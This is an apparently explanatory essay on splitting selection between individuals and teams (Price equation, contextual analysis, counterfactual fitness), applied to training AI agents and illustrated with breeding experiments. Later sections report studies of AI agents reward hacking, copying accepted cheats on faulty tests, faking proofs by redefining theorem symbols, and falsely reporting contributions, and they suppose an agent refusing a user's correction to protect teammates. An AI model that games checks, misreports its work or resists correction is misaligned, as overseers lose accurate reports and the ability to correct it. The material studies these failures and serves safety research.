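where *r*₁ is the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. If *R* is 0.625 and *r*₁ is 0.25, the required ratio rises from 0.6 to 1. If *r*₁ is 0.5, it rises to 3. Local replacement also raises *R* itself somewhat, but Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that this never makes up for the cancellation when there are more than three groups. The gap is small if individuals almost never move or move nearly all the time.

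The training program determines which agents compete to be copied. Suppose there are two teams like A and two like B, and the program copies agents in proportion to their own payoffs. If all sixteen agents compete, the cooperators' share falls from 0.500 to 0.479, as before. If the program first sorts the teams into two leagues by performance and copies only within each league, the A teams compete only with each other, as do the B teams. Teams in the same league have equal scores, so no team gains on another, and the share falls to 0.436. The teams, the payoffs and the share of variation between teams are the same in both cases.

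## Does a positive between-group component show that groups were selected?

A positive between-group component means that teams with more of a trait had higher average fitness. That can happen even if the agents never affect one another. Suppose our eight agents solve separate puzzles, and the trait is checking the answer. An agent that checks earns 2 points and an agent that doesn't earns nothing, whoever else is on its team. With three checkers in team A and one in team B, the teams average 1.5 and 0.5 points. At our usual step size of 1/3, the between-group component is +0.042, the same as in the pot game with individual reward.

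Good eyesight is the same kind of case, because it raises a group's average fitness without any group effect. George Williams had noticed the problem before Price published the equation. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, call groups like these pseudo-groups.

One remedy, which the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed for animals, is to count agents as a group only if they affect one another's success. We did this when we defined a team by whose rewards depend on whose. The rule excludes the puzzle solvers, but it doesn't account for how much agents affect one another. Suppose every agent also gets a bonus of 0.01 points times the share of checkers on its team. The agents now affect one another, so the rule counts the whole +0.042 as change between groups, although the bonus accounts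 for only 0.0002 of it.

### Separating an agent's trait from its team's

Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, proposed contextual analysis instead. They asked whether a group's properties help explain an individual's fitness once we know the individual's own trait. As Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, writes it, the regression is

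*w*ᵢⱼ = *β*₁ *z*ᵢⱼ + *β*₂ *Z*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

plus a constant. Here *w*ᵢⱼ and *z*ᵢⱼ are the fitness and trait of agent *i* in team *j*, *Z*ⱼ is the team's average trait, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever the straight-line formula misses. The coefficient *β*₁ measures how fitness varies with an agent's own trait among agents whose teams have the same average. *β*₂ measures how it varies with the team's average among agents with the same trait.

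A plain correlation between fitness and the team's average would not be enough, because checkers are more often in teams with many checkers. In the puzzle example, fitness rises by 2 points per unit of the team's average if we ignore the agents' own traits, but *β*₂ is zero once we include them.

Taking the covariance of each side with *z* splits the selection term:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = *β*₁ Var(*z*) + *β*₂ Var(*Z*)

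The first product is the individual part and the second is the group part. In the same notation, the Price equation's between-group component is (*β*₁ + *β*₂) Var(*Z*). The Price equation therefore counts *β*₁ Var(*Z*) as change between groups, while contextual analysis counts it as individual. This term measures the differences between teams that arise only because their members differ.

The rewards in the pot game are exact straight-line formulas, so we can read off the coefficients for each of the four schemes:

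| Reward | Formula | Individual part (contextual) | Group part (contextual) | Within-group (Price) | Between-group (Price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2 − *z* + 3*Z* | −0.083 | +0.063 | −0.063 | +0.042 |
| Shared average | 2 + 2*Z* | 0 | +0.042 | 0 | +0.042 |
| Difference | 2*z* | +0.167 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.042 |
| Individual minus the team's own average | *Z* − *z* | −0.083 | +0.021 | −0.063 | 0 |

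Under individual reward, contextual analysis gives a larger group component than the Price equation does. The points that Team A's cooperators gave up lower the team's average payoff, so the Price equation's group component understates the benefit of being in a cooperative team. Under shared reward the two methods agree, because an agent's own trait makes no difference to its payoff once we know its team's average trait.

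The difference reward gives each member exactly what the puzzles do, so contextual analysis shows no group effect. As we saw, giving every member the team's total instead would produce the same expected update, but contextual analysis would then assign all of the +0.167 to the group. Training can therefore serve the team's interests even when the group part is zero.

### A group effect when all groups do equally well

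The last row of the table is an awkward case for contextual analysis, which gives a group part of +0.021 even though both teams average zero and neither outperforms the other. The group part is positive because an agent's reward depends on which agents the program compares it with. A cooperator is 0.25 below its team's average in team A and 0.75 below in team B.

Biologists call this situation soft selection. Each group leaves the same number of offspring, perhaps because each has the same amount of food, and the members compete for shares of that number. In Okasha's example, fifty organisms live in five groups of ten. Every group leaves 20 offspring, but large organisms produce more than their share, and the proportion of small ones falls from 0.50 to 0.29. The Price equation puts the whole change of −0.21 within groups. Contextual analysis splits it into −0.35 for individuals and +0.14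 for groups. The group component is positive because an organism of either size does better among small companions.

Okasha accepts this odd result and still prefers contextual analysis. If individual and group selection are separate forces, measuring one requires controlling for the other, as we would with any two correlated causes. The debate over group selection has also always been about altruism, in which the make-up of a group affects its members' success. An obvious objection is Lewontin's principle that selection at any level requires differences in fitness at that level, but Okasha would keep that principle only where a group's fitness means the number of new groups it produces. Okasha also concedes that no argument can settle the question, since either side can define "group selection" as it likes.

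In the last row, training gives no weight to the team's performance, because the baseline has removed every difference between the teams. A developer who sees a group part of +0.021 might infer that it gives some. For a developer, avoiding that mistake matters more than matching an intuitive definition of group selection.

### Different causes behind the same rewards

Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, argue that neither method is correct in general, because each assumes a different account of how fitness arises:

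| Method | Individual contribution to fitness | Group contribution to fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual analysis | *β*₁ *z* | *β*₂ *Z* |
| Price equation | *β*₁ (*z* − *Z*) | (*β*₁ + *β*₂) *Z* |

Both rows add up to the same fitness. In contextual analysis, a trait has the same direct effect on an individual in any group. In the Price equation, the trait changes how well the individual competes against the other members of its group, so its direct effect depends on who those members are.

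Records of traits and fitness can't show which account is right. Thies and Watson discuss an example of Okasha's in which two copies of a gene, each of type A or B, form a group. An AA pair leaves 4 copies, an AB pair leaves 3 and a BB pair leaves 2. In the mixed pair, A cheats and takes 2 of the 3. Every A leaves 2 copies and every B leaves 1, whatever its partner, so contextual analysis finds no group effect, even though some pairs outperform others and A is exploiting B.

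The same can happen with agents. Two-agent teams might earn 4, 3 or 2 points in the same way, with A taking two of the three points in a mixed team. The records would look the same as if each A had worked alone for 2 points and each B for 1. To tell the cases apart, we could make the program divide each team's points equally. In the team version, an A with a B partner would drop from 2 points to 1.5. If the agents worked separately and kept their own earnings, there would be no team output to divide.

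Thies and Watson propose an intervention of this kind, in which the experimenter blocks the route by which the group's trait affects the whole group's success, then checks whether an individual's success still depends on its companions. Their example is the water strider, an insect that lives on the surface of streams. Aggressive males mate more, but females leave patches where the males are aggressive. Suppose we stopped the females from leaving. The Price equation would describe the case better if a male's success still depended on the aggressiveness of the other males, and contextual analysis would if it didn't. Both could also be wrong, for instance if competition is partly within patches and partly across the whole population. Thies and Watson don't claim that such an experiment is feasible for every species.

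The equivalent in the pot game is to make contributions worth nothing. Under individual reward, the payoff becomes 2 − *z* and teammates no longer matter, which supports contextual analysis. Under the reward with the team's average subtracted, the payoff is still *Z* − *z*. Teammates matter as much as before because the agents compete to be above the average, as the Price equation assumes. Contextual analysis is therefore right about the first scheme and the Price equation about the second.

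### What do we hold fixed?

Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, hold that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if we add substantive assumptions about what causes what. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, locates the assumption in the choice of comparison. Frank shows that many ways of splitting a change, from the Price equation to economists' analyses of wage gaps, follow from one piece of algebra:

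Δ(*bx*) = *b* Δ*x* + *x*′ Δ*b*

One term changes *x* while *b* stays at its old value, and the other changes *b* with *x* at its new value. This split works for any two numbers, so we can interpret it causally only if we treat *b* as an effect and decide what would have stayed the same if something else had changed. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network, uses the same algebra to find how performance would change if one weight changed and the others didn't.

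In the pot game, the effect of cooperating depends on what is held fixed. Contextual analysis holds the team's average fixed and gives an effect of −1 under individual reward. But an agent that starts cooperating raises that average unless a teammate stops at the same time. If only one agent changes, it loses just 0.25.

We already measured that effect using what biologists call the neighbour approach, which separates an agent's own trait from its teammates' traits. In teams A and B, the teammates' traits contributed zero, so the agent's own trait accounted for the whole −0.021. We have now calculated three different group figures from the same eight payoffs, +0.042, +0.063 and 0.

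The useful figure depends on the training method. If agents share a policy and choose independently, the expected update depends on what happens when one agent changes its action, so the neighbour approach describes it best. If a program copies whole teams in proportion to their average payoff, the between-group component measures what the program acts on. Wes Anderson argues more generally in *Limits of Causal Modeling* that the standard tools for drawing and reading causal graphs can lead to problems with multilevel selection and need revising.

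### How would the agent do alone?

A regression can't separate the effect of an agent's trait from the effect of its team's trait if every member of a team is the same. Shelton and Michod found this problem in green algae that form small colonies of near-identical cells. The Price equation assigns all selection to the colonies, even if living together has no effect on the cells, and the coefficients of contextual analysis are undefined.

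Their solution is counterfactual fitness, Ω, the fitness a cell would have with the same traits but outside any group that matters. Selection then splits into

Cov(*w*, *z*) = Cov(Ω, *z*) + Cov(*w* − Ω, *z*)

The term with Ω alone is the change that would have happened without groups, which Shelton and Michod call global individual selection. The other term is the change due to the groups. Michod points out in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* that this term increases continuously with the size of the group effect, so the puzzle solvers' tiny bonus would give 0.0002 instead of +0.042.

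The method also shows that "individual selection" has two meanings. It can mean that some members outcompete others in their group, or that a trait would help its bearer even without a group. Only the second is possible in a colony of identical cells.

To apply the method to agents, we have to decide what it means for an agent to be alone. In the earlier arrangement with all four cooperators in one team, cooperators earned 4 points, non-cooperators earned 2, and cooperation rose by 0.167.

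| What an agent has when alone | Cooperator alone | Non-cooperator alone | Individual term | Group-specific term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pot, so its contribution is lost | 1 | 2 | −0.083 | +0.250 |
| A pot of its own, which triples its contribution | 4 | 2 | +0.167 | 0 |

Comparing fitness with and without the shared pot measures what the pot adds. Comparing the shared pot with a private one measures the effect of sharing, which is zero here because everyone in a team contributes equally. Both calculations are correct, so researchers who report counterfactual fitness have to state which one they used.

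### Are the levels independent, and does it matter?

All these methods treat selection at the two levels as separate and able to act in opposite directions. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, argues that the levels can't be fully separate, because a group's long-run success depends on that of its members. Bourrat allows for a weaker kind of independence that is consistent with this dependence, but concludes that neither the multilevel Price equation nor contextual analysis captures it, and proposes a different way to divide selection between the levels.

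The pot game shows the difficulty for the Price equation. If we raise the cost of cooperating from 1 point to 2 and keep the same step size, the within-group component goes from −0.063 to −0.125, but the between-group component also falls, from +0.042 to +0.021. The group part in contextual analysis stays at +0.063, although the change lowers both teams' average payoffs. A developer should therefore not treat the two components as separate controls, but can vary the cost and the multiplier separately and measure the effect of each.

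Many biologists regard the choice of split as bookkeeping, because every method gives the same total. Dividing the contextual formula by Var(*z*) gives *β*₁ + *β*₂*R*, where *R* is again the between-team share of the variance. Under individual reward this equals 3*R* − 1, the expression in Hamilton's rule. A teaching note, *The Price Equation* (2015), derives Hamilton's rule from a regression of this form and the condition for group selection from the Price split. Both conditions come from the same total, so they always give the same answer about whether the trait increases.

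Leaving aside van Veelen's objections to wider claims of equivalence, that agreement covers only the direction and size of the change, not how it came about. Thies and Watson argue that a multilevel account adds causal claims that an experiment can show to be false, whereas a kin-selection account includes no claims about levels.

Others use "kin selection" and "group selection" for different situations. In *Kin selection, group selection, and the varieties of population structure*, Birch treats the difference as one of degree in how a population is structured, with a large overlap between the two. In *Master Class*, a conversation with David Sloan Wilson, Birch also discusses Gardner's view that kin selection can occur without group selection even in a population divided into family groups. Gardner defines group selection by the covariance between a group's trait and its fitness. By that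 definition, the reward with the team's average subtracted would involve no group selection, although teammates affect one another's rewards.

### Tests that a training run allows

Biologists can rarely move an animal to another group without disturbing it, and they can't rewrite the rule that links its behaviour to its number of offspring. A developer can do both with an agent, by restarting an episode from a saved state and by rewriting the reward function. The table gives the results we would expect from five tests on the original two teams.

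| Question | Test | Result in the pot game |
|---|---|---|
| Does a behaviour help the agent itself? | Change one agent's action and keep its teammates' actions | Cooperating changes its payoff by −0.25 |
| Do teammates matter? | Keep the agent's action and give it other teammates | Each extra cooperating teammate adds 0.75 |
| Does the behaviour pay outside a team? | Run the agent alone | −1 without a pot, +2 with its own pot |
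| Do teammates matter through the pot or through comparison? | Make contributions worth nothing | The dependence vanishes under individual reward, but not when we subtract the team's average |
| Does the reward scheme decide which behaviour spreads? | Rescore the same episodes and repeat the update from the same weights | From −0.063 to +0.167, depending on the scheme |

Changing teammates can expose an error that regression would miss. Suppose the puzzle solvers in team A also get easier puzzles, worth 1 extra point to each member. Contextual analysis then finds a group part of +0.042, because team A has both the easier puzzles and more checkers. If we swap only the teammates, nobody's score changes, but the extra point moves with the puzzles if we swap those instead. Okasha likewise warns that a nonzero *β*₂ alone does not establish that a group's trait caused anything.

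Results from running agents with new partners are harder to interpret in long episodes, because the agents respond to one another. Suppose the pot game has a second round in which each teammate is 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the agent cooperated in the first. If we replay the teammates' recorded actions, the agent loses 0.25 points by cooperating in the first round. If we let the teammates respond, it gains 0.65, because their extra contributions return 0.9 points to it. The replay measures only the immediate effect of the action and omits the teammates' reactions, which also affect the rewards the learning algorithm receives.

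Rescoring old episodes shows only how another reward scheme would have changed the next update, because the agents would then behave differently and produce different episodes. To find out which behaviour eventually spreads, we have to train separate copies of the agents under each scheme, using several random seeds per scheme.

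## If training does select on the team's score, what kind of agents result?

A developer can remove competition within teams by giving every member the same reward or by copying whole teams. Free-riding on teammates then gains an agent nothing, but breeding experiments only partly support the expectation that the resulting agents will be benign. Biologists have bred organisms by the performance of whole groups since the 1970s. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists twelve laboratory studies on organisms from beetles to hens, and the selected trait changed significantly in all of them. How the organisms produced the change depended on what the breeder measured.

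### Hens selected by the cage

Laying hens in shared cages often injure one another by pecking, and many farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who picks the best individual layers may pick some that do well at their cage-mates' expense. Starting in 1982, Muir instead caged White Leghorn hens that had the same father together, and kept or rejected each family as a whole (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Each cage held nine birds, according to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*.

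Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and most of the improvement in survival came by the third. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Survival roughly doubled while the daily laying rate rose by about 30%, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

Housing families together made the selection more effective. If the hens in a cage have the same father but different mothers, their relatedness *r* is a quarter. A third of the genetic variation then lies between cages of nine, compared with a ninth for unrelated hens, by the same conversion we used for shared policies.

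Muir's unselected control hens lived alone, and 9.1% of them died in the sixth generation. The selected hens had therefore become about as likely to survive in shared cages as unselected hens were alone. But this control can't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages by then. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a quail experiment that gives a closer comparison. Researchers bred two lines for weight while restricting access to food. In one line they counted only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and in the other they also counted its effect on its companions. The second line gained about 0.5 grams per round of selection. The first gained nothing, and its mortality rose. The weight gain and the rise in mortality were each only about twice their margins of error, but they are consistent with the results in hens.

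The hens turned out well because Muir's measure was close to what a farmer would want. A cage couldn't produce many eggs while its hens killed one another.

### Beetles selected for small populations

Michael Wade's experiment on flour beetles selected on population size, with less fortunate results. In one treatment, Wade repeatedly founded new populations from the smallest existing ones, and in another from the largest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Cannibalism was more common in the lines selected for small size than in those selected for large size.

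Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses this result as a warning. Wynne-Edwards and others had expected selection between groups to make animals restrain their breeding. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible in theory but thinks the conditions are too demanding to be met in nature. In a simulation he cites, groups of altruists were twice as fit as selfish groups, and altruism reduced an individual's fitness by only 3%. Altruists survived in groups of 25, but selfish individuals took over in groups of 50. Wade could impose much stronger selection between groups in the laboratory, and the adults began eating eggs and larvae.

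Yudkowsky argues that the biologists who expected restraint mispredicted the result of selection because they started from an outcome they found appealing and then looked for a reason selection would produce it. Someone who asked only what makes a beetle population smaller would have thought of cannibalism much sooner.

Wade's experiment shows that selecting for small populations doesn't determine how they become small. The beetles became more cannibalistic, but they may also have shown some restraint by laying fewer eggs. The experiment doesn't show that group selection makes animals vicious, because the same method reduced cannibalism when Wade selected for large populations.

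The two-level accounting suggests why cannibalism had an advantage over laying fewer eggs. Both make a population smaller, so selection between populations for small size favours both. Selection within populations favours cannibalism, because a beetle that eats its neighbours' young gets a meal and removes competitors, while one that lays fewer eggs leaves fewer offspring than its neighbours. Fully shared reward would remove this bias, but training would still favour whichever successful method the agents happened to find first, or whichever raised the score most.

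Goldsby and colleagues found a milder example in computer programs that copy themselves. Individual programs earned more computing time for harder tasks, while groups competed on how many of five kinds of task their members performed. With both pressures, groups averaged 4.5 kinds of task, compared with fewer than one when only the individual rewards applied. Selection between groups produced the division of labour the researchers wanted, but the programs also timed their work to fit the interval between competitions and did worse when the researchers changed that interval.

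### What counts as good for the team

We call a behaviour group-beneficial based on the payoff the scoring rule records, which can differ from the real payoff. Suppose the program that runs the pot game relies on what agents report, and an agent can report a contribution it never made. If four agents contribute honestly, each gets 4 points, and the program records 4. If four agents report falsely, each keeps its 2 points, and the program credits each with another 3 from a pot that doesn't exist. Their recorded average is 5, but their real average is 2.

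If the two kinds of team are equally common and the program copies teams in proportion to recorded scores, the false reporters' share rises from 0.500 to 0.556. All of this change is between groups, and no agent has exploited a teammate. If the developer measures cooperation by reported contributions, every agent in both teams has a trait value of 1, so the accounting shows no change.

Shared reward can also discourage agents from reporting one another. Suppose an agent gains 4 points by cheating, and a teammate can cancel the gain by telling the developer. The effect on the teammate's own reward depends on the scheme:

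| Reward | Effect of reporting on the reporter's reward |
|---|---|
| Shared average | −1 |
| Individual | 0 |
| Individual minus the team's own average | +1 |

Under shared reward, the reporter loses its share of the gain. In the last row, the reporter benefits because the cheater's loss lowers the average that the program compares it with. The scheme that most discouraged cooperation in the pot game is the only one of the three that rewards reporting. A developer who wants both cooperation and reporting could keep the shared reward and give the team more than 4 points for a confirmed report, provided that agents can't profit by staging violations and reporting them.

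The score may also leave out people outside the team. If each contribution to the pot also took 5 points from them, every figure we have calculated for the eight agents would stay the same. Cooperation would still be group-beneficial because each contribution would add 2 points to the team's total, even though the team and the outsiders together would lose 3. Training would take the outsiders' losses into account only if the developer subtracted them from the team's score. Whether to subtract them is a more basic choice than whether to score a team by its average or by its weakest member.

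### Does competition favour selfish AIs?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will tend to produce selfish AIs even if some developers build altruistic ones. "Selfish" here means that an AI spreads at the expense of humans, whether or not it intends to and however it treats other AIs. By this definition, an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts an AI as selfish when it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

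The argument has two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions as companies and armed forces copy those that work best. Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that inheritance requires only some similarity between one version and the next, not exact copying. The second premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. For example, an AI with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI will generally do better, so its users will prosper and others will copy it.

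The Price equation supports the first premise much better than the second, because it doesn't determine whether harming humans covaries with fitness. That depends on how people choose which AIs to copy. Belyaev's foxes became tame because a breeder chose the tame ones, and Muir's hens stopped killing one another because Muir rejected the cages where many died. If developers and customers can recognise harmful AIs and refuse to use them, harming humans will covary negatively with fitness.

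Hendrycks anticipates this reply, arguing that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful and that companies that check their AIs carefully may lose to rivals that don't. So the disagreement is largely about whether people can judge AIs accurately and can afford to reject a harmful but profitable one. Both were easier for Muir, because dead hens are simple to count and no rival was forcing him to keep harmful hens.

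Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and proposes shaping AIs' motivations, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. An institution can change the covariance directly, as the fine for not cooperating did in the pot game. The rule "don't get caught" loses its advantage if inspectors catch most violations and the fines exceed the profits.

Selecting AIs by team is a weaker reply. Hendrycks grants that evolution can produce cooperation, as in ants, but argues that AI development doesn't provide the right conditions. Even if developers created those conditions for teams of AIs, the agents would learn to cooperate with their teammates, but Hendrycks is concerned with how they treat humans. A perfectly cooperative team could still be selfish toward humans, like the team that takes 5 points from outsiders for every contribution.

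### One behaviour, several possible goals

We can't infer an agent's goal just from the behaviour that training rewarded. Suppose three agents all learn to contribute to the pot under shared reward. The first aims for a high recorded score, the second aims to increase its teammates' real payoffs, and the third tries to follow the developer's instructions. If they act identically throughout training, they earn the same advantages, so fitness doesn't covary with their goals and the rewards don't select for one goal over another.

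The agents behave differently once the situation changes. If false reports become possible, the first agent has a reason to make them. If a user tells the team to stop contributing because the pot is harming outsiders, the second has a reason to refuse, and only the third stops because it was told to. An agent that cares about its teammates could be hard to correct when their interests conflict with everyone else's, even though it may seem like the ideal result of group selection.

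Experiments on language models suggest that the same rewarded behaviour can generalise in different ways. Researchers quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) found that models that learned in training to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, also began to misbehave in other ways. Adding a line to the training prompt that described the hacking as acceptable prevented this wider misbehaviour. The researchers hypothesise that the model had learned from its earlier training on text that cheating and other bad behaviour go together, and that the added line broke this association. If so, a record of rewards alone would not explain why the misbehaviour spread in one case and not in the other.

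The accounting covers only the traits that someone measured, in the situations that occurred during training. Goals can't be read directly from a rollout. A researcher could instead score a pattern of activity inside the network, as Soubki and colleagues did with features, but would need evidence that the pattern corresponds to a goal. Unmeasured traits can still change, since traits can spread without being rewarded themselves.

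A measured trait may depend on the partners it evolved with. Goodnight describes an experiment with pairs of flour beetle species living together, in which selection acted on the population size or the emigration rate of one species. Both traits changed, but the differences between the selected lines disappeared when Goodnight separated the species. Pairing a selected species with an unfamiliar strain of the other restored the differences in emigration rate but not those in population size, so the evolved population size depended on the particular partner. Agents that learn as a team could likewise behave differently when tested alone or with new teammates.

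### Cheating that spreads without training

Behaviour can also spread among agents whose weights never change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on released models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

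Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that could read one another's submissions from the previous round, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted them. In the first round, when this record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

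Several further experiments changed what agents could see:

| What the agents saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, plus an honest teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, plus the same warning | 20% |

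The first two rows show that the label matters, so agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission. But many agents also copied cheats they knew had been rejected, perhaps because the record contained working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. None of the submissions had labels. On one problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

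Every agent keeps its place in the network from one of these rounds to the next, so in the Price equation each has a fitness of 1 and the selection term is zero. The whole rise of 19 percentage points belongs to the transmission term, because agents changed their behaviour after seeing what others did. An audit of training rewards would miss this, since no reward changed any weights. Testing each agent alone would mostly miss it too. Vaid recommends evaluating models while they can see other agents' graded work.

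Cheating often did not spread. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. On the other problem used in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

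Google DeepMind researchers observed a similar spread among 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false proofs while looking for techniques. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the exploit. So agents don't always protect teammates who cheat, even when the cheating raises the number of problems counted as solved.

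In another swarm, agents shared exploits on a message board, and there is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the apparent spread may therefore have come from agents already inclined to cheat gathering in one place. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

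Copied behaviour could still enter a later training run. If a developer trains new agents on work that the system accepted, the examples will include successful cheating. Vaid considers it an open question whether this would produce lasting misalignment.
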